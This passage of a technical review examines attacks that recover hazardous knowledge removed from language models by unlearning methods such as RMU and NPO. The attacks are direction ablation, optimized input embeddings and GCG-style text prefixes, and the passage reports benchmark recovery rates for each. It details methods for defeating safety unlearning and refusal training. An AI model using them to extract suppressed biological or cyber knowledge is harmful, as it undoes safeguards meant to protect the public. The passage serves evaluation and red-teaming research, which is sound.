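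They also proposed a cause, based on how RMU's training changes what the neurons in the edited layers write to the residual stream but not the weights that determine when those neurons respond. After training, a neuron that used to contribute facts about viruses may therefore write noise in the same contexts, and subtracting that noise would not restore the facts. Their preliminary checks of this idea were inconclusive.

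### One direction for each layer

Łucki and colleagues used a finer version of the attack, with a separate direction for each of the 32 layers. They ran questions made from the forget set through the original and the unlearned model and took the difference in mean activations after every layer. These are the results on biology:

| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Bio before (%) | WMDP-Bio after (%) | Recovery fraction | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) |
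|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 64.7 | 101% | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 45.1 | 45% | 52.1 | 45.6 |
| DPO (refusal) | 27.9 | 50.7 | 62% | 49.7 | 46.7 |

The RMU model regained all the hazardous knowledge it had lost, without losing general ability. It scored 64.7%, which is indistinguishable from the original model's 64.4%. Łucki and colleagues report 54.2% after removing a single direction across all layers. That is a recovery of about 70%, which agrees with the informal result.

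This leaves little reason to think RMU has a deeper mechanism, at least for biology. The cruder attack probably missed the remaining 29% because it used one estimate of the noise's direction for every layer. Later layers process the noise and add their own output to it, so its direction likely changes from layer to layer. The result is still based on multiple-choice questions with four options, and a model could choose the right letter but explain the answer less well than the original model.

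Removing directions only at the three layers RMU had edited was enough for full recovery, and removing one at layer 7 alone brought accuracy to 56.7%. For NPO and DPO, removing a direction at a single layer never brought accuracy above about 38%. Łucki and colleagues take this to mean that every layer can detect dangerous input to some extent.

They also tested how prominent the directions were by ablating the first principal component, the direction along which a set of activations varies most. For RMU this gave 53.7% with questions in chat format and 34.1% otherwise. For NPO and DPO it brought no significant gain and lowered the MMLU score by about ten points. The changes made by NPO and DPO were evidently not the largest source of variation in the activations.

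The NPO model resisted ablation best, but ablation also damaged it most. Its MMLU score afterward was 45.6%, 12.5 points below the original Zephyr-7B, so an attacker would recover less than half of the lost biology knowledge and have a distinctly worse model. The DPO figure is less certain than it appears in the table, because Łucki and colleagues list 56.1% elsewhere for what appears to be the same attack, which would be a recovery of 77%. With either figure, the attack recovered more from the DPO model, which was trained only to refuse, than from the NPO model.

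Ablation raised the RMU model's cybersecurity accuracy from 27.7% to 41.6%, close to the original model's 42.6%. The DPO model's accuracy rose from 33.5% to 36.9%, but its MMLU accuracy fell by about two points. The NPO model's cybersecurity accuracy fell from 32.7% to 23.4%, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 55.2% to 25.6%, which is no better than guessing. The directions removed from the NPO model must have been necessary for its general performance.

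A gentler attack, which removed one direction at one middle layer of the NPO model, kept MMLU at 55.4% and raised the cybersecurity score by 2.3 points to 35.0%. This gain is about 1.5 standard errors if the two cybersecurity scores are treated as independent, so it is weak evidence of recovery.

### Without the original model

All these attacks compared the unlearned model with the original, which a developer may never have released. Łucki and colleagues therefore devised a variant that uses only the unlearned model. It compares the model's activations on hazardous questions with those on harmless text. They tried Wikipedia articles and MMLU questions as the harmless text.

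| Version of Zephyr-7B | Harmless text | WMDP-Bio after (%) | Recovery fraction | MMLU after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Wikipedia | 52.5 | 66% | 52.4 |
| RMU | MMLU questions | 54.6 | 72% | 53.7 |
| NPO | Wikipedia | 49.4 | 57% | 45.4 |
| NPO | MMLU questions | 42.2 | 36% | 42.4 |
| DPO (refusal) | Wikipedia | 47.8 | 55% | 45.1 |
| DPO (refusal) | MMLU questions | 56.1 | 77% | 46.5 |

An attacker without the original could thus regain about two thirds or more of the biology accuracy lost to RMU, but the model would score three to five points lower on MMLU. The variant is probably weaker here because its two sets of text differ in subject as well as in noise. The resulting direction reflects both differences, so removing it discards some information about the subject.

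NPO did better with Wikipedia text than with the original model's activations, which Łucki and colleagues note but do not explain. The choice of harmless text moved the NPO and DPO results by seven or eight points in opposite directions. The exact figures for these two methods therefore depend a good deal on how the researchers estimated the directions to remove, and a better estimate might recover more knowledge.

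On cybersecurity, the variant raised RMU's score to between 37.3% and 39.3% but left NPO and DPO scoring lower than before the attack. Without access to the original model, the attack is weaker on cybersecurity, except against RMU.

### Tests on other unlearning methods

The 2026 project on Llama-3-8B-Instruct also removed directions computed from the forget set, by comparing the original model with each of the six unlearned versions. The original scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio. Four versions showed some recovery:

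| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | WMDP-Bio before (%) | Best WMDP-Bio after (%) | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26.6 | 56.4 | 64% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.3 | 57.9 | 61% |
| RMU | 28.0 | 53.9 | 57% |
| IDK-AP | 34.9 | 42.1 | 19% |

IDK-AP trains the model to reply that it does not know. The other two methods were GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and a variant of NPO. Recovery was not confirmed for either. MMLU accuracy stayed flat after ablation, and ablating random or matched control directions produced no significant recovery.

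For some versions, the researcher tried 16 configurations and reported the best, which slightly inflates the scores. With a standard error of about 1.3 points, picking the best of 16 could add two or three points by chance, which is too little to explain even the IDK-AP result.

The generated text gives more reason for doubt. The NPO model wrote incoherently whatever the prompt, so its 64% may reflect a shift in letter probabilities more than usable knowledge. The researcher also read a small sample of answers that ablation had changed, and the explanation supported the correct option in 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. Among answers that these models had right both before and after the attack, the shares were 63% and 60%, so much of the incoherence was probably already present in the unlearned models and not a side effect of ablation.

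Another informal project in 2026 attacked LUNAR, the method introduced in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025). LUNAR moves activations on the forget set to a region where the model already expresses that it cannot answer. *TULIP* (2026), a paper on another unlearning method, gives the objective as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{f}\lVert \mathbf{a}(x) - \mathbf{a}_{\text{orig}}(x) - c\,\mathbf{d}\rVert_2 + \mathbb{E}_{r}\lVert \mathbf{a}(x) - \mathbf{a}_{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert_2$$

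The first average is over the forget set and the second is over the retain set. The MLP output at the chosen layer is $\mathbf{a}(x)$, and $\mathbf{a}_{\text{orig}}(x)$ is its value before unlearning. The vector $\mathbf{d}$ is the difference between the mean activation on prompts the model already declines and the mean activation on forget-set prompts. Unlearning should shift every forget-set activation by the same vector, $c\,\mathbf{d}$, and leave all other activations unchanged.

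LUNAR trains only one matrix to achieve this, as *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* notes. Call the matrix $W$, its input $\mathbf{z}$ and the change that training makes $\Delta W$. Then $\Delta W\,\mathbf{z}$ should be close to $c\,\mathbf{d}$ on the forget set and close to zero elsewhere. A very simple change does both:

$$\Delta W = c\,\mathbf{d}\,\mathbf{v}^{\top}$$

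where $\mathbf{v}$ is a vector whose dot product with $\mathbf{z}$ is about 1 on the forget set and about 0 on the retain set. Such a matrix has rank one, meaning that everything it outputs lies along a single line, here the line through $\mathbf{d}$. Nothing forces training to find exactly this solution, but the objective makes it a natural one.

The project confirmed that the edit was nearly rank one. It used a Llama-2-7B model trained with LUNAR to forget a set of invented legal contracts. After this training, the model described the contracts correctly on the first attempt only about 5% of the time. The researcher had both the original and the unlearned weights, and used the difference between them to find the main direction. Ablating that direction raised first-attempt accuracy to 100%.

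Without the original, the researcher compared activations on questions the model declined with activations on questions it answered. The difference was much larger at one layer than at any other, which showed where the edit was. The direction found there had a cosine similarity of 0.988 with the one computed from the weights, and removing it recovered 45%. Text quality depended on how strongly the researcher removed the direction, and some strengths produced fluent but wrong answers. Invented contracts are also a small body of knowledge, probably easier to recover than a field such as virology.

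### When ablation should work and when it should fail

Write the unlearned model's activation on a text $x$ as the original one plus two changes:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{unlearned}}(x) = \mathbf{h}_{\text{orig}}(x) + s(x)\,\mathbf{r} + \boldsymbol{\delta}(x)$$

The term $s(x)\,\mathbf{r}$ is a shift along one fixed direction, and its size $s(x)$ may vary from text to text. The remainder, $\boldsymbol{\delta}(x)$, covers every other change. Ablation removes the shift, whatever its size, along with the original activation's component along $\mathbf{r}$. It should therefore work when $\boldsymbol{\delta}(x)$ is small and the later layers can function without that component.

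In the toy example, "Danube" had the vector (1, 2) and "Rhine" had (2, −1) before unlearning. Suppose the edit adds (6, 8) to both, which makes them (7, 10) and (8, 7). Ablating $\mathbf{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8) turns them into (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.76, −1.32), the same results as ablating it from the original vectors, and the model can tell the rivers apart again. If training had instead moved both vectors to exactly (6, 8), ablation would turn both into (0, 0), and the model still couldn't tell them apart.

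RMU's loss trains the model to replace its activations on hazardous text with a random vector, but the attack results suggest that training came closer to adding the vector while leaving the original information in place. This is likely because a layer can add a large vector to the residual stream without erasing what earlier layers wrote. Later variants, such as *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which replaces RMU's random target with a vector representing truth, also push the activations for all hazardous text towards a single vector.

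Ablation should fail when $\boldsymbol{\delta}(x)$ is large, which can happen for two reasons that produce the same low score for the attacker. The edit may suppress knowledge along many directions, such as a different one for each river. Removing one direction then achieves little, and removing many begins to destroy information the model needs. Alternatively, the weights may no longer encode the fact. The original model added a contribution specific to "Danube" for Vienna and one specific to "Rhine" for Cologne. If no layer computes those contributions any more, subtracting a direction cannot restore them.

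In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on how concentrated these edits are. They split the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into principal components and measured how far unlearning moved each one. Gradient ascent and other unlearning losses mostly changed the few components with the largest variance. Relearning attacks often reversed more than 90% of the change in those components but much less of the change in the minor ones.

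The attacks in that study changed the weights, so it supports the account of ablation only indirectly. A few dominant components also span more than one direction, and they carry much of the model's ordinary information. That may be why ablating the first principal component of the NPO and DPO models lowered MMLU scores by ten points and recovered so little hazardous knowledge.

Łucki and colleagues regard NPO's resistance across their attacks as a sign of deep unlearning. Ablation cannot show whether NPO erased more knowledge than RMU or only spread its edit more widely. Their fine-tuning results suggest that spreading explains at least part of the resistance. Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set, which has no overlap with the knowledge being tested, raised the NPO model's biology score to 52.7%, 7.6 points above the score reached by ablation using the original model.

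## Optimizing the input embeddings

Direction ablation restored all the biology accuracy that RMU had removed from Zephyr-7B, but less than half of what NPO had removed, perhaps because NPO's changes do not lie along one direction. An embedding attack doesn't require the attacker to guess where unlearning changed the model. The attacker adds a few vectors to the input and uses gradient descent to adjust them until the model begins to answer. Researchers also call this a soft prompt or soft token attack.

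### The objective

Ordinary text can only supply vectors from the model's embedding table, but someone running the model can supply any vectors they choose. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) optimized these input vectors, first to bypass refusal and then to query unlearned models. They knew of no earlier work that had attacked unlearned models with optimized inputs.

They place adversarial vectors $\mathbf{e}$ after the embedded question $E(x)$ and choose a target $y$, the opening words of a cooperative reply. The attack minimizes

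$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{e}; x, y) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p_\theta\left(y_j \mid E(x), \mathbf{e}, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}\right)$$

Here $y_j$ is the $j$-th of the target's $m$ tokens, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model, with its weights $\theta$ held fixed, assigns to it. The loss is small when the model is almost certain to begin its reply with the target. At each step, the attack uses the gradient to adjust $\mathbf{e}$ to reduce the loss.

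For the question about Vienna's river, a suitable target would be "Yes, the river that runs through Vienna is". The target stops just before the answer, so the loss does not depend on the word "Danube". If the model then writes "Danube", the name presumably came from its weights.

A toy example shows why free vectors are more powerful than text. Suppose an extra token affects the model only through one number $v$, and the probability of a reply beginning with "Yes" is $\sigma(v - 2)$. If the vocabulary only has tokens with $v$ equal to −1, 0 or 1, the best text gives $\sigma(-1)$, about 27%. An attacker who can choose any number can set $v = 5$ and get $\sigma(3)$, about 95%. Gradient descent finds such values easily because the loss always decreases as $v$ increases.

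Schwinn and colleagues put no limit on how far the vectors could move, because they wanted to see the model's worst behaviour. They left the question's own embeddings unchanged, because altering them could fit the target so closely that the rest of the reply became incoherent.

### One question or many

An individual attack fits new vectors to every question. A universal attack looks for one set of vectors that works for all $N$ questions in a collection:

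$$\min_{\mathbf{e}} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{e}; x_i, y_i)$$

A universal attack gives better evidence about what the weights contain, because researchers can fit its vectors on some questions and test them on others. Vectors that work on unseen questions are very unlikely to contain the answers. Without this test, the answers could come from the added vectors, since each one holds thousands of adjustable numbers. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) used such vectors to make models produce text that the models had never learned.

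Schwinn and colleagues also built a multi-layer version, which adds a form of the logit lens. The model still generates its reply from the last layer, but at every step the researchers also decode a next token from each earlier layer and collect these tokens into a separate text for each layer. If a late layer suppresses a name that a middle layer encodes, the name may appear in the middle layer's text.

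### Results on refusal

Schwinn and colleagues first tested the attack on harmful requests to four open models. They fitted a universal attack on a quarter of the requests and tried it on the rest. Against Llama-2-7B it succeeded on 93.6% of the unseen requests, compared with 88.8% for a version they had fine-tuned to remove its safety training. The attack also needed a quarter as much memory as fine-tuning.

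The researchers counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals, so a fluent but useless reply would also have passed. A separate classifier rated the replies produced under attack as significantly more toxic for three of the four models. These replies were no less fluent than normal ones, as measured by perplexity. The researchers did not check whether the replies were correct, and they acknowledge that asking only for a cooperative opening might lead a model to invent more.

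The success rate also depended on how many tries the attack was allowed. With individual attacks on Llama-2-7B, the first reply that began as intended got past the refusal for 68.5% of requests. The rate rose to 100% when the researchers counted a request as a success if any reply during the optimization got past the refusal. They also used this more lenient kind of count for unlearning.

### The Harry Potter test

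The main unlearning test used a public version of Llama-2-7B trained to forget the Harry Potter books, the only unlearned language model publicly available at the time. Schwinn and colleagues had GPT-4 generate 55 short questions about the books, each with a keyword for the correct answer and a target opening that did not contain the keyword, and reviewed them all by hand.

Without an attack, the unlearned model tended to make things up. When asked to name Harry's godfather, it placed Harry in an unrelated detective novel, but under attack it named Sirius Black. Other successes were messier. When asked to name the three-headed dog, the attacked model output several emojis before "Fluffy", and the keyword check accepted the reply.

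These are the main results:

| Model and method | Questions answered correctly (%) | Replies checked per question |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no attack | 34.5 | 1 |
| Unlearned, no attack | 3.6 | 1 |
| Unlearned, repeated sampling | 27.8 | 100 |
| Unlearned, universal attack, last layer | 25.5 | 100 |
| Unlearned, universal attack, all layers | 30.9 | 100 for each layer |
| Unlearned, universal attack, all layers, unseen questions | 28.6 | 100 for each layer |

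The best attack seems to bring the model almost back to its original score, with a recovery fraction of

$$R = \frac{30.9 - 3.6}{34.5 - 3.6} = \frac{27.3}{30.9} \approx 0.88$$

But this calculation compares different things. The original model had one attempt at each question. For the attacked model, Schwinn and colleagues used a cumulative success rate:

$$CU = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i$$

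where $\delta_i$ is 1 if the correct answer to question $i$ appears in at least one of the replies and 0 if it appears in none. They checked a reply at each of 100 steps of the optimization, and the multi-layer version added a text for every layer at every step.

Scoring a model over many attempts can overstate its knowledge. For example, a model might be able to list 20 European rivers but not where any of them flows. If it picks a name at random each time, its chance of producing "Danube" at least once in 100 replies is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. It would get a nearly perfect cumulative score on the Vienna question, but someone who didn't already know the answer would learn almost nothing from its replies.

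Schwinn and colleagues justify counting this way by arguing that an unlearned model should not reveal sufficiently sensitive information even once in many attempts. That standard makes sense for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release. But to measure how much an attack recovers, the original model should also get 100 attempts, and the paper doesn't report that score. It would almost certainly be higher than 34.5%, which would lower the recovery fraction.

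Repeated sampling is a better comparison. A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so the same question can produce different replies. Schwinn and colleagues asked the unlearned model each question 100 times without any attack. They tried five settings of temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, and the best gave a cumulative score of 27.8%. When they read only the last layer, the universal attack also had 100 replies per question, and it scored 25.5%. By this measure, the attack did no better than asking repeatedly, which any customer of a closed model could do. Combining the attack with sampling gave 38.2%, more than the original model's score on one attempt.

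The embedding attack does better when judged on single replies. Sampled replies were correct 3.6% of the time on average, compared with 9.7% for embedding attacks that had triggered the target opening. Putting 9.7% into the recovery formula gives about 20%. This estimate is rough because it leaves out failed attacks, but it is closer than 88% to what an attacker would gain from one reply.

Part of that gain may come from the opening. The researchers gave the model the question, the adversarial vectors and the target, which is a cooperative opening to an answer, and scored only the text the model wrote after it. They report no control run with the opening but without the vectors. Such a run would show how much the vectors contributed beyond getting the model to start.

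The sample is also small, at 55 questions. The original model answered 19 correctly (34.5%), and the best attack got 17 correct (30.9%). Each score has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the gap between 30.9% for the attack and 27.8% for sampling could easily be due to chance. The rise from the unlearned model's two correct answers to 17 is too large to be due to chance.

The sample is small, but universal attacks beat individual ones in all six comparisons, and attacks with 20 added vectors did worse than attacks with one. Schwinn and colleagues conclude that the attack easily overfits its objective. The loss rewards only the opening words, so vectors with more freedom can produce the opening but disrupt what follows. The multi-layer version scored higher throughout, as expected given how many more texts it could draw on. The last layer gave the most correct answers of any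 single layer, and the first 16 layers gave none.

The test on unseen questions is the best evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights. Schwinn and colleagues fitted a universal attack on a quarter of the questions and tested it on the rest, where the model answered 12 of 42 correctly (the 28.6% in the table). When they fitted the attack on half of the questions, the best score fell to 17.9%, or five of 28, but the difference is only about one standard error. Fitting on fewer examples had also sometimes helped in the refusal tests, where they suspected that the attack did better with fewer optimization steps.

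### The invented authors

Schwinn and colleagues ran a second test on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors on which Zhang and colleagues had tested NPO. Since the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only by training on the benchmark. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the biographies and then unlearned 1% of them, using gradient ascent for one version and GradDiff for another. They used the same target for every question, a stock phrase announcing that an answer would follow.

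They scored replies with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a reply shares with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranges in this table cover attacks with different numbers of added vectors:

| Unlearning method | No attack | Individual attack | Universal attack | Universal attack, unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.28 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.50–0.53 | 0.46–0.51 |
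| GradDiff | 0.26 | 0.51–0.53 | 0.52–0.54 | 0.48–0.52 |

The scores nearly doubled, and they were only slightly lower on unseen questions. Unlike in the Harry Potter test, the number of vectors made little difference, and decoding the earlier layers also had little effect.

It is hard to tell how much knowledge this represents, because word overlap measures similarity in phrasing as well as facts. "The river is the Rhine" shares four of its five words with "The river is the Danube", so an attack that turned gibberish into well-formed but wrong sentences would also raise the score. Schwinn and colleagues give no score for the fine-tuned model before unlearning, so we cannot calculate a recovery fraction. They also combined several replies into one score for each question, which they describe as taking the minimum, although the maximum would match their aim of finding the worst case.

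### Attacks on hazardous knowledge

These results may not carry over to hazardous knowledge, particularly for RMU. Schwinn and colleagues placed their vectors after the question, which is too late to stop RMU's noise. Getting the model to begin its answer cooperatively would probably not be enough either, since the prefilling attack failed against RMU.

The most relevant experiments are in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved versions at several stages of training. They added one public model, for a total of 65 unlearned models, and ran all 11 of their attacks on each.

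Their embedding attack alters the vectors of a fixed line of instructions before every WMDP-Bio question. Every token in the question can attend to that line, so the altered vectors can in principle affect whether the noise starts. The researchers limited how far the vectors could move and fitted them on 64 biology questions excluded from scoring. They made all their attacks universal so that a higher score would reflect knowledge in the model rather than answers forced on it by the attack.

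A second attack does the same thing deeper in the model. It adds an optimized vector to the residual stream at one early layer, for each token $t$ in the instruction line:

$$\tilde{h}^{(\ell)}_t = h^{(\ell)}_t + \boldsymbol{\delta}_t$$

The attacker uses gradient descent to choose which $\boldsymbol{\delta}_t$ to add, keeping their combined length below a fixed limit. The activations at the question's tokens change only through attention to the altered line. Direction ablation also changes activations, but it does so by removing a component that the attacker has estimated from averages.

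Every unlearning method was vulnerable to at least one of the 11 attacks, with gains of eight percentage points or more. The paper's summary scores give only the best result among six tampering attacks, so they do not show how much an embedding attack could recover on its own. Four of the six change the weights, and fine-tuning was especially effective. The best tampering attack raised the RMU model's biology accuracy from 26% to 57%, compared with 70% for the original model, so the embedding and hidden-state attacks recovered at most 31 of the 44 percentage points lost to unlearning.

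Across the 65 models in the same study, those that gained more from embedding and hidden-state attacks also tended to gain more from attacks with ordinary text. Each of the two attacks took 1,200 passes through the model, compared with at least 5,100 for GCG, so a developer could use them to get a warning that a text attack might succeed with relatively little computation. The relationship was weaker for a private attack developed by the UK AI Security Institute. Only pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text were still clearly predictive for that attack.

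Even with a universal attack, some of the gain on a multiple-choice test may not come from recovered knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues ran similar hidden-state attacks on models trained without the hazardous text, multiple-choice scores also rose. Scores did not rise when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the other options, and the researchers suspect that the attacks worked through general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

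Work from 2026 has done little to fill the gap. Hossain and colleagues include an embedding attack in their standard set of nine, but their experiments measure whether models comply with harmful requests, not whether unlearned knowledge returns. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) tests five unlearning methods on WMDP with example questions, conversational jailbreaks and optimized text prefixes, but no embedding attack. Shankar and colleagues conclude from their survey that current evaluations cannot certify that knowledge would stay hidden under this kind of attack.

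For hazardous knowledge, the evidence on embedding attacks is clearly weaker than the evidence on direction ablation or optimized text prefixes. It comes mainly from one study of a single base model, and that study's summary scores combine embedding attacks with fine-tuning. Łucki and colleagues tested both ablation and prefixes on the same versions of Zephyr-7B, reported separate scores for each unlearning method, and checked general ability. The 2026 project on Llama-3-8B-Instruct adds evidence for ablation, as does *Beyond Forgetting*, which found that ablation could substantially restore WMDP knowledge under newer variants of RMU.

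The thin evidence is not a reason to think that the attack is weak. Every real token has an embedding, so an unrestricted embedding attack can use any vectors that a text prefix of the same length could, and many more. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of vectors in the embedding table, $k$ is the number of added positions and $d$ is the length of each vector, then

$$\min_{\mathbf{e} \in \mathbb{R}^{k \times d}} \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{e}) \;\le\; \min_{\mathbf{e} \in \mathcal{V}^{k}} \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{e})$$

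For the same objective and position, the best embedding attack therefore achieves a loss at least as low as the best text prefix does. A lower loss does not necessarily mean more correct answers, as the overfitting in the Harry Potter test showed. But if a text prefix recovers hazardous knowledge, some set of embedding vectors can recover at least as much, because the attacker could use the prefix's own embeddings.

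## Optimizing a text prefix

An attacker who searches only over real tokens has less freedom than one who optimizes embeddings, but the resulting string, called an optimized prefix, is ordinary text. The attacker needs the weights to find the prefix but not to use it, so a prefix found on a downloaded model might also work on a hosted copy that only accepts text.

### How GCG searches for text

In its original form, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) looks for a string $s$ that makes the model begin its reply to a question $x$ with a target $y$:

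$$\min_{s \in \mathcal{V}^k} \; -\log p_\theta(y \mid x, s)$$

Each of the $k$ positions in $s$ must hold a token from the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$. Gradient descent cannot optimize $s$ directly because tokens are discrete. Trying every string is also infeasible, since 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form more than $10^{90}$ strings.

GCG therefore uses the gradient only to suggest swaps. Replacing a token that has embedding $\mathbf{e}_a$ with one that has embedding $\mathbf{e}_b$ should change the loss by about

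$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx (\mathbf{e}_b - \mathbf{e}_a)\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_a}\mathcal{L}$$

A single gradient calculation gives this estimate for every swap at every position. The search then runs some of the most promising swaps through the model, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss and repeats from the new string.

The search has to run the model on the swaps because the estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose a token affects the model only through one number $v$, the loss is $(v-1)^2$, and the current token has $v = 0$, where the gradient is −2. For a token with $v = 3$, the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 6, but it rises from 1 to 4. For a token with $v = 1$, the formula predicts a smaller fall of 2, and the loss falls from 1 to 0. GCG would try both tokens and keep the second.

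### Adapting the search to unlearned models

Standard GCG makes little progress against RMU because RMU's noise leaves the attacker's loss almost flat. Łucki and colleagues changed the objective. They also moved the optimized string before the question, so that the model might never treat the context as hazardous.

They also built on a later variant of GCG that compares activations. The search runs the same text through the original model and the unlearned one and rewards prefixes that make the two respond alike. A simplified form of this loss is

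$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_\theta(t \mid s, x) - h_{\text{orig}}(t \mid s, x)\rVert_2^2$$

where $h_\theta$ and $h_{\text{orig}}$ are the activations of the unlearned and the original model for token $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens compared. Against RMU, the comparison covers the question as well as the answer and gives more weight to early tokens, because noise that starts early affects everything after it. This loss measures the noise close to where it enters, so the search can probably make progress before the model's output improves at all.

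Both terms depend on $s$, so the target moves as the search changes the prefix. The earlier variant used a fixed target, the reference model's activations without any prefix. Łucki and colleagues found that the moving target worked much better but acknowledge that it may let the activations drift from normal ones. In principle, a prefix could reduce the loss by disturbing both models in the same way.

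### Results on Zephyr-7B

The researchers optimized each prefix on six WMDP questions that the original model had answered correctly and the unlearned model had not. They then tested it on the whole benchmark:

| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Bio before (%) | WMDP-Bio after (%) | Recovery fraction | WMDP-Cyber before (%) | WMDP-Cyber after (%) | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 53.9 | 70% | 27.7 | 35.3 | 51% |
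| NPO | 29.5 | 46.0 | 47% | 32.7 | 37.0 | 43% |
| DPO (refusal) | 27.9 | 49.0 | 58% | 33.5 | 36.7 | 35% |

The six questions used in the search make up half a per cent of the biology set, so nearly all of the gain came from other questions. On the RMU model, a single prefix restored 70% of the lost biology accuracy. On the NPO model, the prefix did about as well as direction ablation, scoring 46.0% against 45.1%. Łucki and colleagues give no MMLU scores for the prefixes, so it is unclear how well the models would answer ordinary questions with a prefix in place.

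The cybersecurity gains are smaller and less certain. DPO's gain of 3.2 points is about two standard errors, assuming the two scores are independent, and picking the best of several prefixes could account for part of it.

How well the prefixes worked also depended heavily on how the researchers formatted the questions. Several worked only with chat formatting or only without it. In the most extreme case, accuracy was 51.4% with chat formatting and 31.2% without it.

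Against RMU, altering the question worked better than adding a prefix. Inserting stray characters throughout the text had little effect, but changing the spelling of the tokens that carried the noise brought the RMU model within 2.2 points of the original model on the same altered questions. Those questions also improved the accuracy of an RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model, by up to 29%. RMU's sensitivity to telltale words probably explains both results.

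### Right letters, wrong text

The prefixes that recovered the most accuracy did not necessarily restore readable text. Łucki and colleagues easily found prefixes that made the RMU model discuss WMDP questions coherently, but what it wrote was often wrong and overconfident.

To examine this, they took 24 prefixes of varying quality and had the RMU model write a short continuation of each WMDP question. They then measured the perplexity of these continuations under the original model, where lower perplexity indicates more natural text. Among prefixes with less than about 40% accuracy, more natural text went with higher accuracy. Above that level, this relationship no longer held. With chat formatting, the prefixes that produced the most natural text varied widely in accuracy and were not the most accurate. Without chat formatting, perplexity stopped falling as accuracy rose.

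A model can have either accuracy or coherence without the other because the benchmark compares only the probabilities of four letters at one position. For the question about Vienna's river, an attacked model might give "B" a probability of 4%, the other three letters 1% each, and meaningless tokens the remaining 93%. The benchmark would count this as correct, but the model would almost certainly write gibberish. With another prefix, the model might write fluent English but wrongly state that Vienna lies on the Rhine.

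An experiment on NPO fits this explanation. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, used the same kind of prefix attack and found that the unlearned model's output was notably similar to the original model's for the first few tokens. A multiple-choice test uses only the first token, so it may be measuring the part of an answer that recovers most easily.

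The 70% recovery overstates how much the prefix would help with real misuse. A multiple-choice question includes the correct answer, so the model only has to recognize it. Someone planning an attack would need the model to produce the answer in readable text, and would have no answer key to catch confident mistakes. Łucki and colleagues add that researchers who evaluate jailbreaks with keywords or an automated judge may be counting fluent but wrong answers as successes.

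But the incoherence offers little protection in an open-weight model, because anyone who can find such a prefix can also ablate the noise direction. In the informal 2024 experiment, the RMU model wrote mostly coherent text again after ablation.

### A later search that failed on RMU

Diamant and colleagues ran the adapted search on ten unlearned models in 2026, with very different results for RMU. Besides RMU, NPO and ELM, a method that trains the model to answer like a non-expert, they tested two newer methods. SimNPO is a version of NPO without the reference model, and OrthoGrad adjusts each unlearning step so that it interferes less with the retain set. These are the biology results, with MMLU scores from before the attack:

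| Model and method | MMLU (%) | WMDP-Bio before (%) | WMDP-Bio after (%) | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 60.1 | 69.1 | – | – |
| RMU | 40.2 | 25.0 | 28.1 | 7% |
| ELM | 53.9 | 33.2 | 49.1 | 44% |
| NPO | 49.0 | 29.5 | 54.2 | 62% |
| SimNPO | 37.1 | 26.1 | 60.1 | 79% |
| OrthoGrad | 53.8 | 27.4 | 62.5 | 84% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 58.7 | 65.9 | – | – |
| RMU | 57.6 | 31.7 | 36.4 | 14% |
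| ELM | 52.8 | 26.6 | 49.3 | 58% |
| NPO | 42.3 | 25.3 | 51.7 | 65% |
| SimNPO | 47.4 | 45.6 | 41.4 | none |
| OrthoGrad | 52.7 | 30.7 | 47.4 | 47% |

On Llama-3-8B, the search raised OrthoGrad's accuracy from 27.42% to 62.45% but barely affected RMU's. The paper concludes that RMU's erasure is robust and clearly better than that of the other methods. On Zephyr-7B, however, the paper's prefix reached 36.4% against RMU, while the prefix from Łucki and colleagues reached 53.9%. Both attacks used the same released RMU weights, so a difference between models cannot explain the gap.

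Diamant and colleagues used the published attack code but kept an objective term that narrows the search by favouring natural-sounding strings. The original researchers had dropped this term. The later paper also describes one configuration for all models and methods, and does not mention the original researchers' RMU-specific changes.

Search effort may also matter. Łucki and colleagues had at least 24 prefixes for RMU, some scoring below 40%, so a result of 36.4% could come from a search that stopped early or started badly. But the later search recovered 65% of the accuracy that NPO had removed, compared with 47% in the earlier work, though it used a different NPO version of Zephyr-7B. The objective therefore seems a more likely cause than effort alone, but neither paper tested the two separately.

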